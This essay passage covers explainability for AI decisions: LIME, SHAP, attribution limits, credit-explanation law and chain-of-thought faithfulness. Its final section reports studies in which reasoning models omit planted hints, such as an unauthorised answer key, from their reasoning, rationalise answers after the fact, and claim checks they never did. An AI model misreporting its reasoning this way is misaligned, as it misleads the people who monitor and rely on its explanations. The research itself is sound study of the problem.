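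This is a reasonable way to teach someone why a conclusion is true, but it is no longer an explanation of the output. It is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate process produces after the output. If the user takes it as an account of how the program reached its answer, it is a rationalisation wherever the two lines of reasoning differ. If it is sound, it can still give her a good reason to believe the conclusion, as the lawyer's argument did for the juror. Explanations of neural networks by a second model raise the same issue.

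Wick adds that reconstruction might catch mistakes, since trying to justify a rule could reveal exceptions to it, and that a hypothesis supported by several methods deserves more confidence. But Rex started with the conclusion and looked for a path to it, so if it could have found an equally plausible path to a wrong conclusion, its success was weak evidence that the conclusion was right. A process that worked from the data without seeing the answer would provide a better check, but it would have to solve the problem again. Barzilay and colleagues already object that Rex repeats much of the expert system's work.

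### What a justification proves

Both remedies assume that a rule has a definite justification, which a system could store or reconstruct. Clancey came to doubt this. In 1982 he saw a rule's grounds as objective documentation of why the rule was correct, but in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) calls them a "design rationale". He now thinks that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change, and that a useful rationale records what was wrong with the previous version and how the new one is meant to improve on it.

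The tetracycline rule partly supports him. Clancey gives the age limit as 8 in the earlier paper and 7 in the later one, and the causal chain is consistent with both. It explains why the drug harms growing teeth, but not what the age limit should be or how to weigh discoloured teeth against an untreated infection. People have to decide those things, and they may decide differently in a hospital with other drugs available.

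He goes too far, though, if he means that truth is irrelevant. If tetracycline doesn't bind in growing bones, the rationale fails for everyone. Circumstances affect only whether the facts are enough to justify the rule.

Clancey's new view changed what he would have done with students. He writes that he should have tried the original MYCIN in the medical school before building GUIDON. He would have shown students cases it handled well, then challenged them to find new cases in the clinic that it would fail on and to explain why.

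## A refused loan: explanations built by a second model

MYCIN could print the rule behind its advice because it worked from written rules. A neural network that scores loan applications has only weights, and a refused applicant would learn nothing from a list of several million of them. The usual remedy is to build a second, simpler model of how the network behaves and take the explanation from that. This is a post-hoc explanation, like those that Rex reconstructed for expert systems. Rex used its own knowledge base about the field, whereas LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods for opaque models, feed altered inputs to the model and record how its score changes. This produces real evidence about the model, though less than users often suppose.

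### LIME: a linear model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It can explain any model, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. For a refused applicant it works roughly like this:

1. Describe her application by simple features, such as "high debts" or "recent missed payment", each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent.
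2. Create many variants of the application by switching some of these features off at random.
3. Run the original model on each variant and record the score.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more the variant resembles her real application.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a few features.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

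where f is the original model, x is the application and G is the set of simple models that LIME may choose from. L measures how badly a simple model g matches f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the variants z, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that describes z. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the variant and the real application grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to rule out any g with more than K features. The coefficients of the best g are the explanation. A large positive coefficient for "high debts" means high debts raise the score of applications like hers.

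An explanation built by a second model holds only near the case it explains, just as a straight line can follow a curve closely near one point but not everywhere. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that the coefficients for Steve, who was refused a loan, would differ from those for another applicant, Stacey.

LIME can reveal when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted messages from online newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) recounts their similar finding about a program that used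 the snow in pictures to tell wolves from huskies. In both cases the explanation gave people good reason to distrust a high test score, as evidence of the pen marks would for the mole program.

The method also has limits that its inventors acknowledge. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", switching patches of the image on and off will not reveal that the label depends on the sepia tone. If the model's score bends sharply even close to the case, no linear model will match it, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well the linear model fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random choice of variants makes the explanation uncertain.

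### SHAP: dividing a score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a taxi ride. If Alice books the taxi, it costs 10 dollars, and Bob adds another 10 when he joins. If Bob books it, it costs 15 dollars because his customer rating is worse, and Alice adds 5 when she joins. Each person's share, called the Shapley value, is the average of what they add in the two orders. Alice's is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50, which add up to the 20-dollar fare.

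SHAP treats the features of an application as the passengers and the model's score as the fare. It starts from the average score, which is the best guess about an applicant of whom one knows nothing. It then reveals her features one at a time and notes how much each changes the expected score. The Shapley value of feature i is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

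F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orderings of F in which exactly the features in S come before i, and f(S) is the expected score given only the features in S.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula, among methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the numbers and the starting value add up to the model's actual score.
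- Missingness: a feature that is absent gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy or consistency. SHAP, however, takes a lot of computation. With 20 features there are over a million sets to consider, so in practice programs estimate the Shapley values from a sample of these sets. Most models also cannot run with missing inputs, so the programs usually fill the gaps with values from other applicants, as if the features were independent. This can produce unrealistic applicants, such as one with a high salary and a very low rent.

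The theorem guarantees that each model has only one such attribution for a given case and starting point, but two different models could have the same attribution.

### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a lender scores risk from two facts. Let x₁ be 1 if the applicant has high debts and x₂ be 1 if she recently missed a payment. The lender refuses anyone who scores 0.4 or more. Model A computes x₁·x₂, so the two problems raise the score only when they occur together. Model B computes (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each problem raises the score on its own.

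| High debts | Missed payment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Our applicant has both problems, and both models refuse her with a score of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, compare her with a single baseline applicant who has neither problem, instead of with the average applicant. There are two orders in which to reveal her features. In Model A, high debts add nothing if they come first and 1 if they come second:

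φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5

In Model B, they add 0.5 either way:

φ₁ = ½(0.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

By symmetry, the missed payment also gets 0.5 in both models. Both lenders therefore give the applicant the same explanation, that half of her score came from her debts and half from the missed payment.

The applicant needs different advice depending on which model the lender uses. If she pays off her debts, her score in Model A falls from 1 to 0 and she gets the loan. In Model B it falls only to 0.5, and the lender refuses her again. The attribution is correct for both models, but she can't tell from it which one the lender uses.

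LIME does slightly better. If it weights all four cases equally, it also gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 for both models. But its line fits Model B exactly and misses each of Model A's scores by 0.25, so reporting the fit would show the difference. The coefficients also depend on the weights. If cases that differ from hers in one respect get half the weight, and the case that differs in both gets a quarter, Model A's coefficients rise to about 0.67 while Model B's stay at 0.5. Running the model again with the debts removed is the easiest way to find out what she should do.

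### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the case and its average score on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the case.

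Suppose a model predicts risk from income alone, and the applicant scores 0.7 when the average is 0.5. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be 0.2, whether the curve relating income to risk is rising or falling at her income. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether earning slightly more would help her. Because of linearity, the same problem arises in models that add up many such curves.

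Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on tests. Someone uses an attribution to decide whether the model's score is rising or falling near the case. If the possible models are varied enough, they include a rising one and a falling one with the same attribution. She can't tell these two apart, so she must answer "falling" with the same probability, a, for both. She is right about the falling model with probability a and about the rising one with probability 1 − a. These always add up to 1, so on average across the two models she does no better than by tossing a coin. A similar argument applies to whether the model responds to a feature at all, so an attribution of zero does not show that a feature is irrelevant.

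The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so the yes-or-no example of the two lenders only illustrates it. It also assumes that the baseline includes cases some distance from the applicant and that the model's output can vary freely between them, as a neural network's can. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that most attributions mislead. Attributions for a purely linear model do not. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in a family of polynomial models and on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model, then running it many times to find out.

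### Rationalisation or idealisation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects to explaining one model with another, arguing that such explanations must sometimes be wrong. If the second model always matched the first, the first would be unnecessary. If the two agree on 90 per cent of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which.

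A second model could predict the first one's output perfectly and still misdescribe how it works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. She would call ProPublica's model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

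This objection applies less to LIME than to ProPublica's model. LIME changes the inputs itself, so if a program never uses race, switching race in the input won't change the score. Whether the objection applies to SHAP depends on how SHAP is computed. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the expected score of people who share the features in S. If race is correlated with criminal history, learning someone's race would change that expectation, so SHAP could attribute part of the score to race even though the program didn't use it. The shortcut of treating features as independent avoids this mistake, but it relies on unrealistic combinations of features.

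Rudin's own solution is to use models simple enough to need no second model. A set of three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she would bar opaque models from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the user can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Loan applications consist mostly of named quantities such as income and debt. Rudin finds that simple models often match complex ones on such data, so a lender who can use a simple model should do so. Babic and colleagues agree, but they doubt that this approach will work for images, text or very large models.

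Fleisher quotes an earlier paper in which Babic, Cohen and two colleagues call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold", because they need not give the actual reasons for the output and leave people with a false impression that they understand it. Fleisher reconstructs this as an argument with three premises: the second model computes a different function from the first, it sometimes disagrees with the first, and an explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding.

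Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they did not interact. They do, and the law's predictions are only roughly right, yet a student who learns it understands gases better. He calls such useful falsehoods idealisations, and he thinks LIME's linear models share three of their benefits. The models are simple enough to grasp, they mark some features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, and they leave out many real influences so that the user can concentrate on those she cares about, such as the ones she could change.

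Fleisher's reply shows that a simplified explanation can be good, but it doesn't show that any particular one is. Physicists know when the gas law fails, but a refused applicant doesn't know when a list of coefficients is unreliable. LIME may give a feature a coefficient of zero only because the user limited the explanation to K features. The linear explanation of Model A leaves out the interaction between debts and missed payments. That may be a reasonable simplification for someone who wants to know which facts the lender looked at, but an applicant who wants to know whether to pay off her debts needs to know about that interaction.

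Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most to a decision, and that successful uses may be rare so far. He suggests judging these explanations as scientists judge models, by how well they predict. This seems right, and it means someone has to test the explanation against the original model before relying on it. If a LIME explanation lists high debts as a reason for the refusal, and the test shows that they did affect the model's output, the explanation is simplified but not a rationalisation.

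### Reasons that moved and reasons that justify

Babic and colleagues argue that people who ask for such explanations are mostly asking for the wrong thing. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is one that moved someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. In their example, John donates blood to get a free test for infectious diseases. His motivating reason explains why he donated, but on balance the normative reasons were against it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

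Babic and colleagues argue that explaining a decision requires motivating reasons, which LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide but don't, while justifying it requires only normative reasons. If a hospital uses an algorithm to rank patients for kidneys, a patient near the bottom is owed a moral case for the ranking, which might cite need, the chance of success and equal treatment. People have to make that case, because a second model can't provide it. Babic and colleagues conclude that a model can be trustworthy if it is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it. Similarly, doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain.

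The normative reasons here are reasons to act, which are not quite the same as reasons to believe. If a lender's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, its track record may be a good reason to believe the prediction. To justify the refusal, the lender has to support that belief and also show that it should refuse everyone at that level of risk.

Babic and colleagues' main analogy is with courts. A US federal appeal court normally reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and asks whether they are sound. It does not normally ask what really moved the judge, even if it suspects that a judge who used to be a prosecutor is too friendly to the police. Babic and colleagues think we should treat algorithms the same way.

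The analogy with judges is weaker than it looks. They admit in a note that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. A bribed judge could write an excellent opinion, but the bribe matters because it shows that she would have reached the same result if the reasons had been bad. Courts also have few ways of finding out what moved a judge, whereas a lender can run its model on altered applications as often as it likes. A trial judge also presents her opinion as her own reasons for the decision, but an opaque credit model gives no reasons, so someone else would have to supply them.

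Another of their examples also counts against them. They imagine a system for allocating organs that is transparent and fair, except that it penalises patients who drive a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it. But the penalty is a fact about what influences the system's decisions, and someone who considered only whether a particular patient's place in the queue was defensible could easily miss it.

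Propositional and doxastic justification differ in the same way. Suppose an applicant's debts are a good reason to refuse her, but the model refused her because of her postcode. Her debts justify the refusal, but the model did not base its decision on them. The next applicant from that postcode may have no debts and be refused anyway. Babic and colleagues could answer that a justification covers the whole pattern of decisions, and that a good audit would notice the other applicants refused from that postcode. That is true of a large pattern, but an audit of averages can miss a fault that affects few people, such as an error in one person's record.

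Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that an explanation need not describe the machinery. We can understand why a council banned tall buildings to protect its parks without scanning the councillors' brains, and he sees no reason to demand more of machines. A short, idealised account of the factors that influenced the system's decision is often enough. But he holds that we need to know why an action was done to judge whether it was justified, so the factors cited must really have influenced the decision. He tests this by whether we can use them to predict what the system will do.

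This test can be applied to the two lenders. "Your debts and your missed payment counted equally" is true of both models, but it does not predict what either would do with an applicant who has only one of the problems. "We refuse people who have both problems" does predict this, and it is short and leaves out the weights. Fleisher adds that if a bank cites low income when something else caused the refusal, it has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation, even if her income was low. For individual refusals, Zerilli and Fleisher have the better argument. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, writes that most people who ask why their credit card application failed want reasons that justify the decision as well as its causes.

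### Contesting a refusal

Whether motives matter depends on what the applicant wants to do with the answer. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes. Justification concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, which experts can settle from its track record and its fairness across groups. Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision next time. Contesting means demanding that the lender revoke its decision, and the applicant then needs evidence that something may have gone wrong in her own case. Babic and colleagues' argument works best for justification.

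The standard tool for recourse is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been 5,000 dollars higher", found by searching for a small change to the application that reverses the decision. It answers the question that the Shapley values left open for our applicant, but it is often of little use for contesting a refusal. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio she would have needed, she can see that hers is already lower and that the record is wrong. But many other changes would also have reversed the decision, and the bank may tell her about one of those instead. Showing her the data and asking whether they are correct would be simpler.

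Discrimination is harder to detect. An employer's model might reject a woman who is not white but accept her if she were a white man. Changing only her race or only her sex would not change the decision, so the discrimination shows only when both are changed, just as only the combination mattered in Model A. With ten features that the employer is not allowed to use, there are 1,023 combinations to check. The employer also has an incentive to report the least embarrassing combination.

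Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something similar on mathematical grounds. The number of queries would have to be limited, since someone with enough of them could copy the model or extract private information from it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests a less demanding minimum for decisions with serious consequences: a short letter of reasons in plain language and a predictable way to ask for a second look. He argues that accuracy alone does not ensure that people will accept the authority of such systems.

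### What the law requires

US law has required letters of this kind since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of her car counted against her, the lender must say so, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

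The regulation requires the explanation to be faithful. If a lender refused someone because of her car and then found a better argument in her debts, it may not cite the debts as its reason. On this point the regulation is in line with Zerilli and Fleisher and conflicts with the analogy with appeal courts.

But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary accepts various methods of choosing which reasons to report, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and reporting the largest shortfalls. For a traditional scorecard, which multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds up the results, these shortfalls are the same as SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), which is the weight times the difference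 from the average. The method tells the applicant what she needs to know as long as the model only adds up a separate contribution from each factor. Both of our lenders could truthfully write "high debts" and "missed payment", and she would still not know whether paying off her debts would be enough.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex to understand. It also warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of the approximation. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau said that lenders may not choose the closest reason on its sample form if it is not the real reason. Circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the law, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025.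 The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the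 company's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that rely on high-risk systems and have legal or similarly serious effects. The Act counts most systems for assessing people's credit as high-risk. The text adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those used in credit. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so many refused borrowers would rely on the court's 2025 judgment in any case.

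The court also suggested meeting the duty by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The first of our two lenders would then write that the applicant would have got the loan if either the debts or the missed payment had been absent, and the second that both would have had to be absent. The regulation also entitles her to a copy of the data, which is what Aisha needed.

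## Chain of thought: does the written reasoning produce the answer?

The lender's model gives only a score, so any explanation has to come from somewhere else. A language model can write out reasons before it answers. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres, it will typically write that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, and then give the answer as 30 centimetres. The text it writes before the answer is called a chain of thought. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models, which they call reasoning models, to write long chains of thought before answering.

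Anyone who knows Pythagoras's theorem can check that the reasoning about the triangle is sound. It is harder to tell whether the reasoning is faithful, because the model may have got 30 by taking these steps, or it may have met the same exercise many times in training, recalled the answer and written steps that lead to it.

### How the text can be part of the inference

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, a simple program picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If q is the question and r₁, …, rₙ are the tokens of the reasoning, the answer comes from κ(· | q, r₁, …, rₙ), where κ is Højer's notation for the model's probabilities.

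The reasoning is therefore an input to the calculation that produces the answer. By contrast, the lender's model never receives LIME's explanation of a refused loan. Once a language model has written that the third side is 13, it can use the 13 in the text instead of working it out again, as people do when they write down intermediate results on paper. So a chain of thought can be both part of an inference and an account of it.

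But q is also an input, and the answer need not depend on the reasoning. The network also does a lot of computation before it writes its first word, and that may be enough to determine the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the reasoning can come before the answer without causing it.

### Four conditions

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation of the output:

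- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference. If someone could replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the reasoning, and not on something else that the reasoning merely covers for.
- Completeness: the text discloses all the critical causes of the answer.
- Soundness: the steps meet the proper standards for reasoning of that kind, such as the rules of logic.

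They illustrate the second condition with the triangle. Suppose the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may write the same steps as before, then give 32 as its answer, copied from the prompt, without mentioning the false line. The steps about the third side are then correct, but they did not produce the answer.

A text can meet the conditions without describing every operation in the network. Barez and colleagues accept Fleisher's view that an idealised account can give real understanding, so they require only that the text give the causes that mattered and explain how they worked together.

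The fourth condition, soundness, is better treated separately from the other three, as it was for MYCIN's rules. Barez and colleagues say that it is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, yet they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. If a model subtracts where it should have added, and writes that it subtracted, its text is unsound but faithful.

A wrong step can be evidence of unfaithfulness even when the answer is right. In another of their examples, a model wrongly calculates the triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13". The written steps don't lead to 13, so it must have come from computation that the text leaves out.

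### Planted hints

Most of the evidence on completeness comes from an experimental design that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. The experimenter adds something to the prompt that shifts the model's answer, then looks for any mention of it in the reasoning. In one version, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for new questions, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and gave arguments for whichever option they had picked.

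Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied the design to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or made-up metadata containing the answer. Others were less so, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the correct answer was A. When a hint affected the answer, the team checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Averaged over the kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19 per cent.

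The texts that omitted the hints were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned them, so the models did not leave the hints out to save space. In one example, Claude answers D without a hint and C when metadata points to C, but its reasoning for C never mentions the metadata.

Both of those models date from early 2025. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint named a wrong answer, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer from a different one, which happened 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Parameter count explained almost none of the variation between models.

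How often the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 35.5 per cent when the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9 per cent for the professor's opinion and 79.4 per cent for an answer key obtained without authorisation. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

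DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39 per cent in the first study and 74.8 per cent in the second. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and his judge accepted a wider range of statements as acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone has a large effect, since two methods of classifying the same 10,276 texts give overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. A switch to the hinted answer also does not always show that the hint caused it, because when a model's answer varies between two options, almost any change to the prompt might tip it. The studies agree that models sometimes leave out a hint that changed their answer, but the percentages depend on the particular hints and judges, so none of them is a general measure of a model's faithfulness.

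Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, have also warned that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness. Suppose a hint names C, and the model looks for points in favour of C, writes a poor argument for it, and then answers C because of that argument. The text is incomplete because it leaves out why the model looked for such an argument, but the answer does depend on what the text contains. In a second case, the answer comes straight from the hint and the written argument has no effect on it. A hint test would count both cases as unfaithful.

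An experimenter could test whether the written reasoning or the hint itself produced the answer by taking the reasoning the model wrote with the hint and placing it under the same question without the hint. If the model still answers C, the reasoning was enough to produce the answer, and if it goes back to D, the answer depended on the hint. But even if the model still answers C, a hint naming B would probably have led it to write an equally confident argument for B.

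### Asking the question both ways

Models also contradict themselves when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. The questions compared, for example, the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the latitudes of lakes, and exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

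Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. Its written reasoning was that the river is in India and the salt flat in Argentina, and that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

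Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and flagged a pair of questions only if it met three criteria. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least five percentage points. The correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. The rates below are shares of 4,834 pairs.

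| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before fine-tuning) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

These rates are much lower than the omission rates in the hint tests, but the two are not comparable. A hint test counts only answers that the hint changed, whereas these percentages are of all pairs, including the great majority on which the model had no difficulty. The lowest rates are also hard to interpret, because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of their pairs are still ambiguous after filtering. Ambiguity could therefore account for most of the rate in the best models,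 but not for the rate in GPT-4o-mini.

They call this pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization. The model leans towards yes or no because of how the question is worded, then writes reasoning to support that answer. They also consider another explanation, that the wording changes which facts the model recalls. If a model recalls 1994 as a film's release date in one conversation and 1998 in the other, and reasons correctly from each, its text is faithful both times and the inconsistency comes from its recall.

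In a median of 18 per cent of each model's flagged pairs, the model cited the same facts both times but changed the argument, as Gemini did. Faulty recall cannot explain these cases. It could explain the median of 52 per cent in which only the facts changed, but Arcuschin and colleagues think these changes are too systematic to be memory errors. They could partly detect the lean in the model's internal activity before the reasoning began. That is suggestive, but the lean could also influence which date the model recalls, and the answer would then still depend on the date in the text.

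The same paper covers proofs. In one case Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried a single set of values for n = 2, found that they failed, and wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for n ≥ 2. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the text contains no such examination. When given the step in a new conversation, the same model classed it as an obviously invalid deduction. The step is unfaithful as well as unsound, because the text describes it as the result of careful checking. In all three pairs of models that the researchers compared, the one with extended thinking took fewer such shortcuts.

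### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Researchers can test causal relevance and dependence more directly by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems.

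The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One problem says that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those own at least four, and asks what percentage of the population own at least four. The model had correctly reached 7.2 per cent. The researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning and let it continue from there. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 instead of 7.2. In this case the answer clearly came from the written reasoning.

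Two further experiments tested whether the text helps for some reason other than its content. Extra tokens give a network more computing time, so the reasoning might help only by providing that time. But when the researchers replaced it with a row of dots, accuracy was no better than when the model answered immediately. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. The result with dots may not hold for every model, since Barez and colleagues cite later work in which suitably trained models solved more problems when they could use meaningless tokens.

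On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones did. The tasks were also easier for the larger models, which therefore needed written reasoning less, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning becomes less faithful as models improve.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested that idea. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Sometimes the model ignored the false step, and sometimes it caught the error, with words like "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". Otherwise the error carried through to a wrong answer. The table shows the share of cases in which this happened, with the model's normal accuracy on the tasks in brackets.

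| Tasks | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

The harder the task, the more the written reasoning determined Gemma's and Llama's answers. The third model, which was trained specifically for reasoning, mostly recovered from errors and did not fit this pattern neatly.

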